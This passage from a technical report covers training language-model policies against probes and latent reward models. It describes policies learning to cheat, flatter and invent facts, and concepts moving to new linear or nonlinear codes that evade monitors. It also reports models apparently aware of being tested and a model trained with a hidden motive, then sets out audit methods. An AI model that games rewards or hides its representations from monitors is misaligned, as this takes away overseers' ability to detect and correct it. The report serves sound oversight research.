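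The other two environments gave mixed results. In one, the policy answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, and earns partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. A penalty from a sycophancy probe had no effect. Lowering the threshold, using easier questions and discarding flagged answers together reduced the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 percentage points, to about the level of training without the loophole.

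In the other setting, the policy writes short biographies under a reward that gives extra weight to detail, and it learns to invent facts. The same changes reduced the invention of facts by only 9 points. The share of supported claims stayed at 11%, compared with 49% when the reward did not favour detail. The probe was fitted to unrelated data, had an AUROC of only 0.68, and caught about 30% of the false biographies produced during training. Prasad and colleagues had much more success against hallucinations with probes fitted to the same kind of answers that the policy wrote.

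According to the study's ICML 2026 conference abstract, cheating rates fell from between 70% and 100% to zero. The claims in the full text from November are more cautious. There, some of the methods returned cheating to its level before training, but none fully removed it without some loss of performance.

### The case against detached probes

Critics of *The Obfuscation Atlas* have argued in online discussions that detaching the score only postpones the problem. Their argument has four premises:

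1. A detached score is still part of the reward, and reinforcement learning exists to raise rewards that have no usable gradient.
2. Every real probe misses some cheating.
3. A missed cheat earns the task reward without the penalty, so training makes it more common whenever the policy samples it.
4. Long training runs will find even very rare misses.

They conclude that a policy will eventually learn to cheat undetected whether the score is detached or attached, and that favourable results come from runs that were too short.

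Detaching leaves the score in the reward but changes what training can do to the activations. Suppose a developer multiplies every activation vector in a model by a rotation matrix and adjusts the later weights to undo the rotation. The model's outputs stay the same, but the original probe may now fail. An attached score can supply a gradient towards such a change, but a detached score cannot because the change doesn't affect the outputs.

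The experiments broadly support this distinction. In Countdown, the original probe ended at 0.57 with an attached score and at 0.87 or above with a detached one, and the order was the same in the harmfulness runs. The programming results count against the stronger claim that a detached penalty puts no pressure on activations. One possible reason is that most weights affect both the text and the activations, so a reward for different text changes both. If so, detaching the score reduces the pressure on activations but doesn't remove it.

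Probes do miss some cheating, and one real probe missed half of it. Even in the critics' hypothetical, where one in every 10,000 answers the policy writes is cheating that the probe misses, training would have enough missed cheating to reinforce. Wong and colleagues sampled 256 answers in each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in total, so a policy that produced such answers at a constant rate would write about ten of them.

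Whether those ten answers matter depends on how much reward honest answers get, and this is the weakest part of the argument. GRPO reinforces an answer only if its reward is above the group's average. In the programming environment, an undetected cheat gets 3.5. If 35% of the other answers are honest successes and the rest fail, their average is 1.55, and the cheat has a large advantage. But the cheat gains almost nothing if nearly all the others succeed, because their average is then close to 3.5. In Countdown, honest solving reached at least 0.96, so an undetected look at the file brought little extra reward.

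Two further results support this explanation. When Wong and colleagues used easier programming problems, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 steps later. Continuing the runs on easy problems to 800 steps produced little further change. Bottman and Oblomkov found that no run collapsed into bluffing if honest attempts received more reward on average than bluffs at the start. Neither result involves a probe, but both concern how the reward for honest attempts compares with the reward for dishonest ones.

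The critics also suggest that a slower penalty could be worse because it gives the policy more time to explore while cheating remains common. There was no sign of this in Countdown, where detached and attached penalties both suppressed peeking within about ten updates.

The critics' complaint about short runs is fair for Countdown, which lasted 150 updates, and for the harmfulness comparisons, most of which lasted 50. It applies less to the programming runs, where 400 steps were enough for most policies to defeat a detached penalty. A more informative test would make the target in Countdown a random number from the interval, so that honest play could no longer earn the full reward. It would then train for several thousand updates with each source of the score. If peeking stayed rare with a detached score, that would count against the critics' conclusion. If peeking returned while the probe's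 readings stayed low, Countdown's good results would be due more to its easy honest solution than to the probe.

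## Where a concept goes when training pushes against its detector

In most of the language-model runs, a refitted probe could still detect a concept that the original probe no longer detected. The models are too large to calculate where the concept went or why. Fel and colleagues therefore also analysed networks small enough that they could calculate each change, and tested the results on an image classifier. In both the small networks and the classifier, as in Countdown, the task rewards the network for using something the developer wants it to ignore.

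### One unwanted feature in a two-layer network

Suppose a network predicts a number y from two inputs, a core feature c and an unwanted feature u. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer turns the input x = (c, u) into a hidden state W·x, and the output is a weighted sum of that state, with weights v. Once the network has learned to use both features, a developer finds the direction in the hidden state that encodes u and inserts a projection P, which deletes that direction before the output layer reads the state:

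ŷ = v·P·W·x.

Training then continues with P fixed. Deleting a direction is harsher than scoring it, and Fel and colleagues treat deletion as the limit of a very strong penalty.

Let δ = ŷ − y be the error and ½·E[δ²] the loss. The weight Wᵢⱼ carries input j to hidden coordinate i. Raising it slightly raises the output by (Pv)ᵢ·xⱼ times as much. Multiplying this by the error and averaging gives the slope of the loss, and gradient descent with step size η moves the weight the opposite way:

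ΔWᵢⱼ = −η·(Pv)ᵢ·E[δ·xⱼ].

The same calculation for the output weights gives

Δv = −η·P·W·E[δ·x].

Both changes contain the projection, so neither has a component along the deleted direction. The old encoding of u and the output weights that previously acted on it therefore stay unchanged.

A new encoding starts to grow at the same time. By the first formula, the weights that carry u change along Pv, the direction the output already uses to read c. The size of the change depends on E[δ·u], which is zero in a fully trained network. The projection removes the term β·u from the prediction, where β is the best coefficient for u, so E[δ·u] becomes −β. After one update, the output again depends on u, with a coefficient of

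η·‖Pv‖²·β.

This amount doesn't depend on how much of the new encoding already exists, so regrowth is fast from the first update. If u doesn't help with the task, β is zero and nothing grows back.

For example, suppose the target is y = c + 2u, the hidden state is (c, u) and the output weights are (1, 2), so the predictions are perfect. The projection deletes the second coordinate. The output is now c, the error is −2u, and Pv is (1, 0). With η = 0.1, the first update changes only the weight from u to the first coordinate, raising it from 0 to 0.2. The hidden state becomes (c + 0.2u, u) and the output becomes c + 0.2u. A second update raises the output's coefficient on u to about 0.39. The second coordinate is still u, but the projection keeps it from affecting the output.

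The two features now share the first coordinate, so a developer who deleted that one as well would also delete c.

Stopping training early can limit the regrowth if c and u are correlated, because the network can then recover some of the lost performance by relying more on c. In a simplified version of the model with a correlation of 0.95, the network at one point has recovered 98% of the lost performance but only 53% of its reliance on u. With uncorrelated features, the same recovery in performance brings back 86% of the reliance. In both cases, the reliance returns completely if training continues.

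### Three outcomes in Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a set of images in which researchers pasted photographs of birds onto landscapes. In Fel and colleagues' version, all 2,066 training images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a classifier can get every training label right by looking only at the background. The test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. DINOv2, a pretrained image model, scored 51.6% after ordinary training.

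To discourage this shortcut, Fel and colleagues computed a background direction, the average difference in activations between images of the same 64 birds on water and on land. They penalized the classifier for relying on that direction. Penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three seeds. The effect on the background information depended on the penalty and the layer.

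When the penalized direction stayed fixed, worst-group accuracy rose, but the encoder came to represent the background along another direction, where the penalty had no effect. This matches the result from the two-layer network. Recomputing the direction often enough limited this movement. When it was recomputed every 50 updates, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When it was recomputed every 5,000 updates, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back each time. These comparisons used ten seeds.

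**The concept is erased.** One of the penalties multiplies how strongly the output responds to movement along the background direction by how far the activation extends along it, then squares the result. Training can bring this penalty to zero by reducing either factor. Reducing the first makes the classifier ignore the background, while reducing the second removes the background from the activations.

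With this penalty, DINOv2's average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird. The original detector fell to near chance. Refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell substantially, from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.84, but stayed well above chance, so the erasure was only partial. In ResNet-50, an older type of image network, a refitted linear probe could still detect the background under the same penalty. Blocking the gradient through the second factor also kept the background detectable in DINOv2.

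*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar loss of information under a different training objective, which made a model's states more similar to their reconstructions. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, and the paper concludes that the information was gone. Such a conclusion depends on the probes being able to find the information if it is still there, as a third outcome in Waterbirds shows.

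**The concept survives in a nonlinear code.** Fel and colleagues also applied LEACE, a method that edits activations to remove a concept, at DINOv2's ninth layer while training the whole network. The original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 there and a refitted one 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

LEACE makes the average activation the same for every class. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the activations. But classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways, so, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, small neural networks may still recover the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example with two points per group. A similar arrangement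 is

- water: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- land: (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for water and −1 for land. The next layer can recover this difference with two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one unit receives the sum of the coordinates and the other receives minus that sum, their outputs add up to 2 for water and 0 for land, so a linear probe on that layer would separate the groups perfectly.

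### How often the developer refits

If the concept moves, the obvious response is to find its new direction and delete that one instead. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector. As in the two-layer case, training pushes every layer below the projection to rebuild the unwanted feature. But this network has ReLU layers on both sides of the projection, so it can also encode the feature nonlinearly before the projection and decode it afterward.

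They refitted the projection at intervals of various lengths and measured how well probes could predict u, using R², the share of u's variation that a probe explains. They also measured the network's accuracy immediately after a new projection. If the network depends on a linear encoding of u, this accuracy should fall to or below the best level possible without u. A second experiment used five seeds and only two schedules.

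| Refitting | Seeds | Linear probe, R² | Small neural network, R² | Accuracy after a new projection | Best accuracy without u | Best accuracy with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps or more | 1 | 0.90–0.93 | – | about 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Every 10 steps or fewer | 1 | at most 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Never | 5 | 1.00 | – | 0.57–0.60 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Every 20 steps | 5 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

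In the one-seed experiment with slow refitting, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits. A linear probe found this encoding, and a new projection removed it. Accuracy then fell to chance, well below what c alone allows, because the new encoding lay along the direction the network used for the core features.

With refits every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe could barely detect u, although the network used u as much as before. A new projection hardly affected the network's accuracy. The surviving code is roughly u multiplied by a core feature, c. If c is positive as often as it is negative, the product u·c has no correlation with u, so a linear probe misses it. A later layer that also receives c can recover the sign of u, as in the land and water example.

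Refitting favours this nonlinear code because every refit deletes the linear one, which starts growing immediately. The nonlinear code grows slowly at first, since the layers below have to strengthen it while the layers above learn to read it, and neither change helps much without the other. It keeps accumulating, though, because refits don't delete it. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer above the projection and refitted every 20 steps, the network couldn't use the code, and its accuracy fell to chance.

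The interval at which the outcome changes is uncertain. At an interval of 20 steps, the one-seed experiment ended with a linear encoding, while all five seeds of the second experiment had switched to the nonlinear code by step 800. Both experiments ran for 6,000 steps, so the length of training doesn't explain the difference. The general pattern is more reliable than the 10-step threshold, which comes from a single run of a tiny network with normally distributed inputs.

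A nonlinear probe's success also doesn't prove that training created a hidden code. In the five-seed experiment, a small neural network could read u with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 before any training, because random ReLU layers already mix their inputs this way. Frequent refitting raised the code's share of the activations from 8–9% to 27–29% and trained the later layers to use it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that if a probe is flexible enough to compute almost anything, its success may reflect its own power more than what the model represents. Accuracy after a new projection is better evidence here, because it shows whether the network still uses the feature.

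When developers refit a linear judge after every update, a low score may mean only that the concept is no longer linearly readable. Refitting more often doesn't solve this, and in the small network, refitting caused the problem. A nonlinear judge would detect the product code, but Fel and colleagues note that a network might combine a concept with several other features, or spread it across layers or tokens. They don't claim that their three outcomes are the only ones.

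### A moved direction and a failed probe

The direction of a concept can change without affecting the probe. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates, and that safe answers average (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 0). If training moves the harmful average to (2, 2.4), the direction between the averages turns by 50 degrees, but the probe's readings don't change. The probe can also get worse while the direction stays the same. If the averages stay at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the readings are normally distributed, and the standard deviation within each group grows from 1 to 5, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.61.

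The harmfulness runs show that the angle alone is a poor warning sign of probe failure. When rewards came from a frozen copy, Mistral's harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees, and the original probe kept working. With an attached probe, the direction didn't turn much further, by up to 62 degrees, but the original probe largely failed.

A probe can also miss answers it should flag while still ranking answers correctly. The common shift in activations that made Libon and colleagues' fixed probe fail could have this effect. If every reading falls by 3, a threshold at zero may no longer flag anything, but AUROC stays the same because the order hasn't changed. Fel and colleagues found a large drop in AUROC with a similar fixed probe, so a common shift can't fully explain that probe's failure.

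The best direction for detecting a concept may also be the wrong one to penalize. A linear probe favours directions with little unrelated variation, which may not be where the network writes the concept. The difference of means, between average activations with and without the concept, is a better guide to where the network writes it. In the residual network, after the direction of a least-squares probe was deleted, another linear probe could still read u perfectly, and accuracy didn't fall. In Waterbirds, with the image model's weights fixed, penalizing the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for penalizing the direction of a logistic probe.

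### Why language models have mostly kept a linear encoding

The harmfulness runs included judges refitted after every update, but showed no sign of the nonlinear code that such refitting led to in the small network. Refitted linear probes still worked, and a small neural-network probe had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a control run without a harm penalty. Libon and colleagues also trained against 16 probes with curved boundaries, refitted from scratch after every update. New linear probes still reached 0.84 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama, only 0.04 and 0.03 lower than before training.

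One likely reason is that the harmfulness runs had no task reward to bring the concept back, whereas the two-layer network predicts worse without it. A probe loss also doesn't delete anything between layers, so the model can keep and use a linear encoding. Finally, most of the runs lasted 50 updates, but the nonlinear code took hundreds of steps to develop in the five-seed experiment.

In a longer test, Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on preference pairs that normally make it more sycophantic, here meaning more likely to change its answer when a user objects. They penalized its reliance on a sycophancy direction and recomputed that direction every 10 updates. After 975 updates, the original direction's AUROC had fallen only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe separated the test examples perfectly throughout.

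Some of the theory's other predictions held in this run. The sycophancy direction gained a new component, and most of the behavioural effect came from layers just below the penalty. Copying five adjacent layers from the penalized model into a normally trained one produced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. But the new component hardly overlapped with what the model was learning from the preference data (cosine similarity below 0.05). In Waterbirds with LEACE, by contrast, the background direction became much more similar to the direction that distinguishes the birds (cosine similarity up to 0.44).

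The sycophancy run had frequent refits, hundreds of updates and training data that favoured the unwanted behaviour, but its results can be explained without a nonlinear encoding. The penalty applied to how much the output depended on the sycophancy direction, so the model could avoid the penalty while still representing sycophancy linearly. A policy could not do this under a judge that lowers the reward whenever the concept is present.

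## How to audit a judge of internal states

Researchers made many of the measurements in the preceding experiments only after something had gone wrong. A developer who plans to train against a latent reward model can schedule these measurements in advance. Most need material from before training, so the developer begins the audit by saving the original policy, the judge, a set of labelled outputs held out from fitting the judge, and the latent states those outputs produce.

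The developer also needs a way to grade outputs that isn't used in training. If the grades help choose a checkpoint or a penalty weight, as Libon and colleagues' honesty prompts did, those grades become too favourable, and the final check needs new prompts or a new grader.

### Before training

Held-out accuracy is the cheapest test. It reveals whether the judge learned its labels, but not how it will score outputs unlike its training data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared a standard reward model with their own design, InfoRM. They trained both on the same human preferences, then tested them on held-out data of the same kind and on four unfamiliar benchmarks. Average accuracies were as follows:

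| Base model | Familiar data, standard | Familiar data, InfoRM | New data, standard | New data, InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.9% | 73.2% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 73.8% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

With Mistral and Qwen, the standard reward model was slightly more accurate than InfoRM on familiar data but less accurate on new data. The policies trained against them differed much more. On Qwen, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the InfoRM policy in 71% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and those of the standard model's policy in 13%. Accuracy on new data, unlike accuracy on held-out familiar data, was higher for the judge whose policy GPT-4 preferred. It may not be the cause, since the two judges also differ in design. The equivalent test for a video judge uses videos from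 other generators, on which Mi and colleagues' judge lost about ten points.

Reading the judge's training data may not reveal a bias. Fel and colleagues examined the preference pairs that make OLMo 3 more sycophantic. A language model rated fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated a sycophancy direction reduced the effect only slightly. The suspected cause is that a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small, much less sycophantic one wrote the rejected answers. Such a consistent difference may be too faint to see in any single pair, and a reward model fitted to the pairs could learn it too.

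The developer can choose a layer by fitting a judge at several depths and checking how well each judge's scores correlate with an independent measure of quality on the policy's own outputs. In Su and colleagues' four-layer comparison, this correlation predicted how long each judge lasted, but held-out accuracy did not.

Another test can distinguish between judges that fit the data equally well. In the earlier example with two numbers, every probe of the form a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂ was perfect on the training data. One of Fel and colleagues' measures of reliance replaces a state's coordinate along a direction v with the coordinate from another example, z̃, and records how the score s changes:

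change = s( z − (z·v)v + (z̃·v)v ) − s(z).

Take z = (1, 1), z̃ = (−1, −1) and v = (0, 1), so the altered state is (1, −1). The flawed probe's score (a = 0.5) falls from 1 to 0, while the correct probe's score (a = 1) stays at 1. Someone has to propose the direction and know that it shouldn't affect the score. Length, writing style and traces of a particular generator are obvious candidates. The test is also misleading if the swap changes something relevant along with the nuisance. Fel and colleagues used such measures to train classifiers and language models, not to audit reward models.

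The last step before training is to search for bad outputs that score high. The developer can sample many outputs and grade the ones that score highest, or change features that should be irrelevant and see whether the score moves. The most realistic search is a short trial in which a disposable copy of the policy trains against the judge. Su and colleagues' unanchored generator began to blur within 15 updates, so a very short trial would have exposed that judge. But Liu and colleagues' image judge still looked sound after 150 updates, and the bias it rewarded was obvious only in longer runs. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the judge is safe. If the search does find bad outputs, the developer can add them to the judge's training data, as long as it keeps some for testing.

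### Grading decoded samples during training

The developer should regularly decode samples and have people grade them, or use a second judge that was trained on different labels and uses different features from the reward model. For a video generator, this means finishing the denoising and watching the result. A judge trained on the same labels is likely to repeat their systematic errors, which is a weakness of the hallucination experiment. One that uses the same features may miss whatever those features leave out.

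The grading must also cover more than the property the judge measures. In the long harmfulness runs with a frozen copy, the probe and the outside harmfulness grader both gave good scores to answers that had become useless lectures.

The number of samples determines how rare a failure the check can rule out. If a share p of the policy's outputs is bad, n random samples contain no bad ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

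p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 300 randomly chosen samples is bad, the upper bound on the bad rate is 0.99%. A policy that writes a million answers could still produce almost 10,000 bad ones within that bound. If one of the 300 samples is bad, the bound rises to 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the grader recognizes every bad output. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts don't count as 300 independent samples. If the grader notices only half of the bad outputs, the bound doubles to 2%. If the developer repeats the check at 20 independent checkpoints, the chance that at least one 95% bound is wrong can be as high as 64%. To keep 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, the developer would need about 600 samples per checkpoint instead of 300.

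The highest-scoring samples need a separate check, because training makes outputs like them more common. Suppose that 0.1% of a policy's outputs are bad and that these get the judge's highest scores. A random sample of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of including none of them, but the 300 highest-scoring outputs out of 100,000 would include all 100 bad ones. A random sample with no bad outputs would correctly suggest that the current rate is below 1%, but training will raise that rate. If each update doubled the odds of a bad output, about half of the outputs would be bad after ten updates.

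The top-scoring samples can't replace the random ones either. In this example a third of them are bad, far more than the overall rate, and they leave out failures that receive ordinary scores.

### Measuring the states during training

Grading is slow, but a program can measure the latent states at every checkpoint. The simplest measurement is the gap between the judge's average score for policy samples and its average for real data, using the same prompts and, for a video generator, the same noise level. In Su and colleagues' anchored run, this gap doubled while the motion score fell by more than half. A growing gap can be a sign of exploitation, but it can also mean that the policy has become better than the reference data. A gap near zero is weak evidence against exploitation if training pulls the two scores together, as in CORE.

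Counting nearest neighbours, as Su and colleagues also did, shows whether the policy's states still mix with real ones. A separability test trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier needs to be tested on fresh samples, because with 511 or more coordinates a flat boundary can separate almost any 512 points, whatever their labels. Measuring the spread of the policy's states can reveal a loss of variety that the other two tests miss.

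All three tests detect change but don't show whether it is good or bad, so they are most useful for deciding when to grade more samples. If the judge and generator share layers, as in Su and colleagues' experiments, training changes how these features are computed as well as the states they measure, so the developer should also compute them with a saved copy.

Activation norms, the lengths of the activation vectors, take almost no computation to track. In the harmfulness runs, Fel and colleagues found that training through a probe made these norms grow. Their training program ignored tokens whose norms exceeded twice the original median, so the probe loss no longer corrected those tokens and could look low because they had been excluded. When the reward came from a frozen copy, Llama's norms stayed within 3% of their original values. Tracking norms can't detect an activation vector that changes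 direction but keeps its length.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM to ignore features of a response that are irrelevant to human preferences. They then found that its latent space could also help to detect reward hacking. InfoRM scores finished text, but first compresses each response into a small latent vector. An encoder turns the response into a normal distribution over such vectors, and a small network g turns a random draw s from that distribution into a reward. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, training maximizes

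log σ( g(s_A) − g(s_B) ) − β·( KL_A + KL_B ).

The first part is the usual preference objective. Each KL term measures how far a response's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, so the objective penalizes every detail the encoder keeps, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training should therefore remove details that don't help predict preferences.

Before reinforcement learning, Miao and colleagues recorded the latent vectors of the starting policy's responses and computed their mean μ and covariance Σ. They then measured how unusual a later response's vector s was by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

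D² = (s − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(s − μ).

This measures each deviation in units of the normal variation in that direction. In the earlier example, h₁ and h₂ were equal in all the training data, so the data lay on the diagonal h₁ = h₂. Suppose the data varied slightly around that diagonal, with a standard deviation of 0.82 along it and 0.1 across it. The off-manifold state (0, 4) then has a D² of about 812, almost entirely because it lies far from the diagonal. The state (4, 4), which lies on the diagonal but beyond the data, has a D² of about 48.

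If the reference vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates. Miao and colleagues flag a response if a distance that large would occur by chance less than, for example, 1% of the time. With two coordinates, the 1% threshold for D² is 9.2, so both states are outliers. But (4, 4) has a quality of 4, equal to its score, so the test can flag a real improvement because it is unlike the reference data.

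MOP is the paper's name for the share of responses in a batch that are flagged. In tests with four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal ones. When policies trained against the standard reward model, MOP was low at first and rose sharply later, and GPT-4's preference for their answers declined late in training. A developer could therefore use MOP to decide when to stop training.

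Miao and colleagues also trained the policy to maximize r − γ·D, the reward minus the weighted distance. With Llama2-7B on harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred this policy's answers in 39% of comparisons and those from InfoRM alone in 16%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had shown no visible hacking, the figures were 28% and 24%. The method also beat a KL penalty, by 57% to 13% on helpfulness prompts and 30% to 24% on harmful ones.

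These results are evidence that the detector works for familiar kinds of hacking. GPT-4 checked for excessive caution, answers that missed the question, and wordy or repetitive text, so the tests provide little evidence about exploits that GPT-4 would miss. GPT-4 also chose the winners in the comparisons between policies, so the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent.

The method doesn't transfer easily to other judges. In the standard reward model's latent space, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. In InfoRM's own space, ordinary distance and cosine similarity did not separate hacked responses from normal ones. This may be partly due to the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a typical D² is about 4,096 and the 1% threshold is about 4,310, so an otherwise typical state could be 14 standard deviations from the mean in one coordinate without being flagged.

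Miao and colleagues also removed extreme reference samples to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. Removing them tends to shrink the estimated variation, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may exceed the threshold. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate on responses left out of the reference set.

Subtracting D from the reward also makes MOP a weaker check, because training then lowers the same distance that MOP measures. No test for unusual states can catch states that look familiar but represent the wrong situation, as in Berger and colleagues' world models.

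### Five levels of monitoring after training

When training ends, the developer runs the saved labelled outputs through the trained policy and tests whether the concept is still detectable. Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each of which lets more of the original monitor change:

| Level | Detector | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original linear probe | The existing monitor still works | The concept may have moved |
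| 2 | New linear probe, same layer | The concept is still linearly readable | It may have a nonlinear code |
| 3 | New nonlinear probe, same layer | The layer still contains the information | It may be in another layer or a more complex code |
| 4 | New probe at another layer | The policy represents the concept there | The remaining layers may still contain it |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The concept is detectable from outside | The policy may represent it without showing it |

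If an audit uses the same texts before and after training, any change in the detector's accuracy must come from the policy's representation, not from new outputs. A control run without the judge is still needed to separate the judge's effect from ordinary drift.

Which levels fail indicates what happened to the concept. After attached training on harmfulness, level 1 failed and level 2 worked, so the concept had a new linear encoding. In the Waterbirds experiment with LEACE, only level 3 succeeded at the edited layer, but linear probes worked again two layers later. The level 3 result needs a comparison with the model before training, since a flexible probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to the judge.

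Keeping a spare copy of the original monitor at another layer offers limited protection. In the harmfulness runs, the attached loss applied at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward because the gradient also passed through the earlier layers. Level 4 worked in this case because the developers could fit new linear probes, which detected harmfulness across the layers even after the long Mistral run. With a frozen copy, the original probes on Llama stayed within 0.03 of the control run at every layer, although Mistral's declined more in its last few layers.

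Level 5 depends least on the policy's activations, but it can't answer every question about them. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. An outside judge can tell that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the score depends on it. Testing that requires changing the gender, in the résumé or in the activation, and checking whether the score changes.

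Success at any level shows only that a detector works, so the developer must still grade behaviour separately.

### Translating activations into text

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to label, but tools that translate activations into text could reveal others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error. No one has to label the activations, so a developer could retrain the tool on a policy whose representations had changed.

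During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods. According to the technology site Noqta, the tool detected apparent awareness of being tested in about 16% of destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations is reassuring because few of them are tests, so the tool can't be raising many false alarms there.

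In a harder test, automated auditors investigated a model trained to have a hidden motive. Noqta reports that the auditors identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time with other methods. Even with the tool, they missed it in at least 85% of attempts.

The training objective does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions. If the first copy always wrote "legal contract" for activations that concern taxes, the second could learn what this meant and reconstruct them with low error, even though the description is misleading. The first copy can also invent details, so a theme that recurs over neighbouring tokens is better evidence than a single statement. Fel and colleagues add that such text may reflect what the translating model knows rather than what the audited model represents.

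Simpler tools such as the Jacobian lens need similar care. The lens reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers with a linear map, computed by averaging derivatives over many token positions. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But it still uses one linear map per layer, so it could miss concepts that are encoded nonlinearly, and a map fitted to typical activations may work worst on the unusual ones that auditors are looking for.

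In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. His team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In an audit of a latent reward model, they are better suited to suggesting explanations for high scores than to confirming them. A developer could translate the states behind the highest-scoring outputs and behind ordinary ones, look for themes that appear only in the first group, and test those themes with edited outputs or new probes.

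### Reward models with readable components

A developer could also build the judge so that its score is easier to take apart. In a standard reward model, the score is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, and large positive and negative contributions can cancel. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace this sum with

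r = θ₁·Φ₁ + θ₂·Φ₂ + … + θ_K·Φ_K,

where θ describes how strongly each of K factors is present in a response and Φ gives each factor's weight. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of the values towards zero.

Suppose a response has θ = (2, 0, 0.5) and the weights are Φ = (0.3, 1, 0.8). The factors contribute 0.6, 0 and 0.4, so the first supplies 60% of a total reward of 1. If its share rose to 95% during training, the developer would know to investigate that factor. Duan and colleagues report that their method leads to less over-optimization and better performance on unfamiliar data than strong baselines do.

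The factors are unlabeled, and a neural network computes them from opaque activations, so a factor that seems to represent helpfulness may respond to length instead. Because no factor can subtract from the reward, a defect can lower the score only by reducing the other factors. This reward model scores finished text, so it is untested as a judge of a policy's own activations.

An experiment on chest X-rays shows how readable features can expose a shortcut. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung on images in which all the patients with the condition, and no others, had a chest drain. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They kept the 120 of its 12,288 features that best separated the two groups, and asked a language model to rate how irrelevant each was to the disease.

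The language model picked out features for drains without being told to look for them, as well as features for electrodes, printed text and image borders. Several of the penalties on the classifier's reliance on directions built from these features raised its worst-group accuracy from 33% to at least 56%, the level achieved by training on balanced data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so the estimate of the improvement is imprecise. A developer could apply the same procedure to a reward model by examining the features that best separate its high-scoring outputs from its low-scoring ones.

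A component can matter even when its label doesn't explain why. When a language model labelled the words that most activated Fel and colleagues' sycophancy direction, most labels described formatting, boilerplate or sentence boundaries. Labels about agreement appeared only in the first eight layers. Yet penalizing reliance on that direction prevented the increase in sycophancy. A developer who dismissed every component with an uninteresting label would have discarded this one.

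### States with no output to inspect

A video judge is comparatively easy to audit, because a person can decode a latent and watch the result. The hidden steps of a latent reasoning model have no such decoder, and ordinary language models increasingly present the same problem. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

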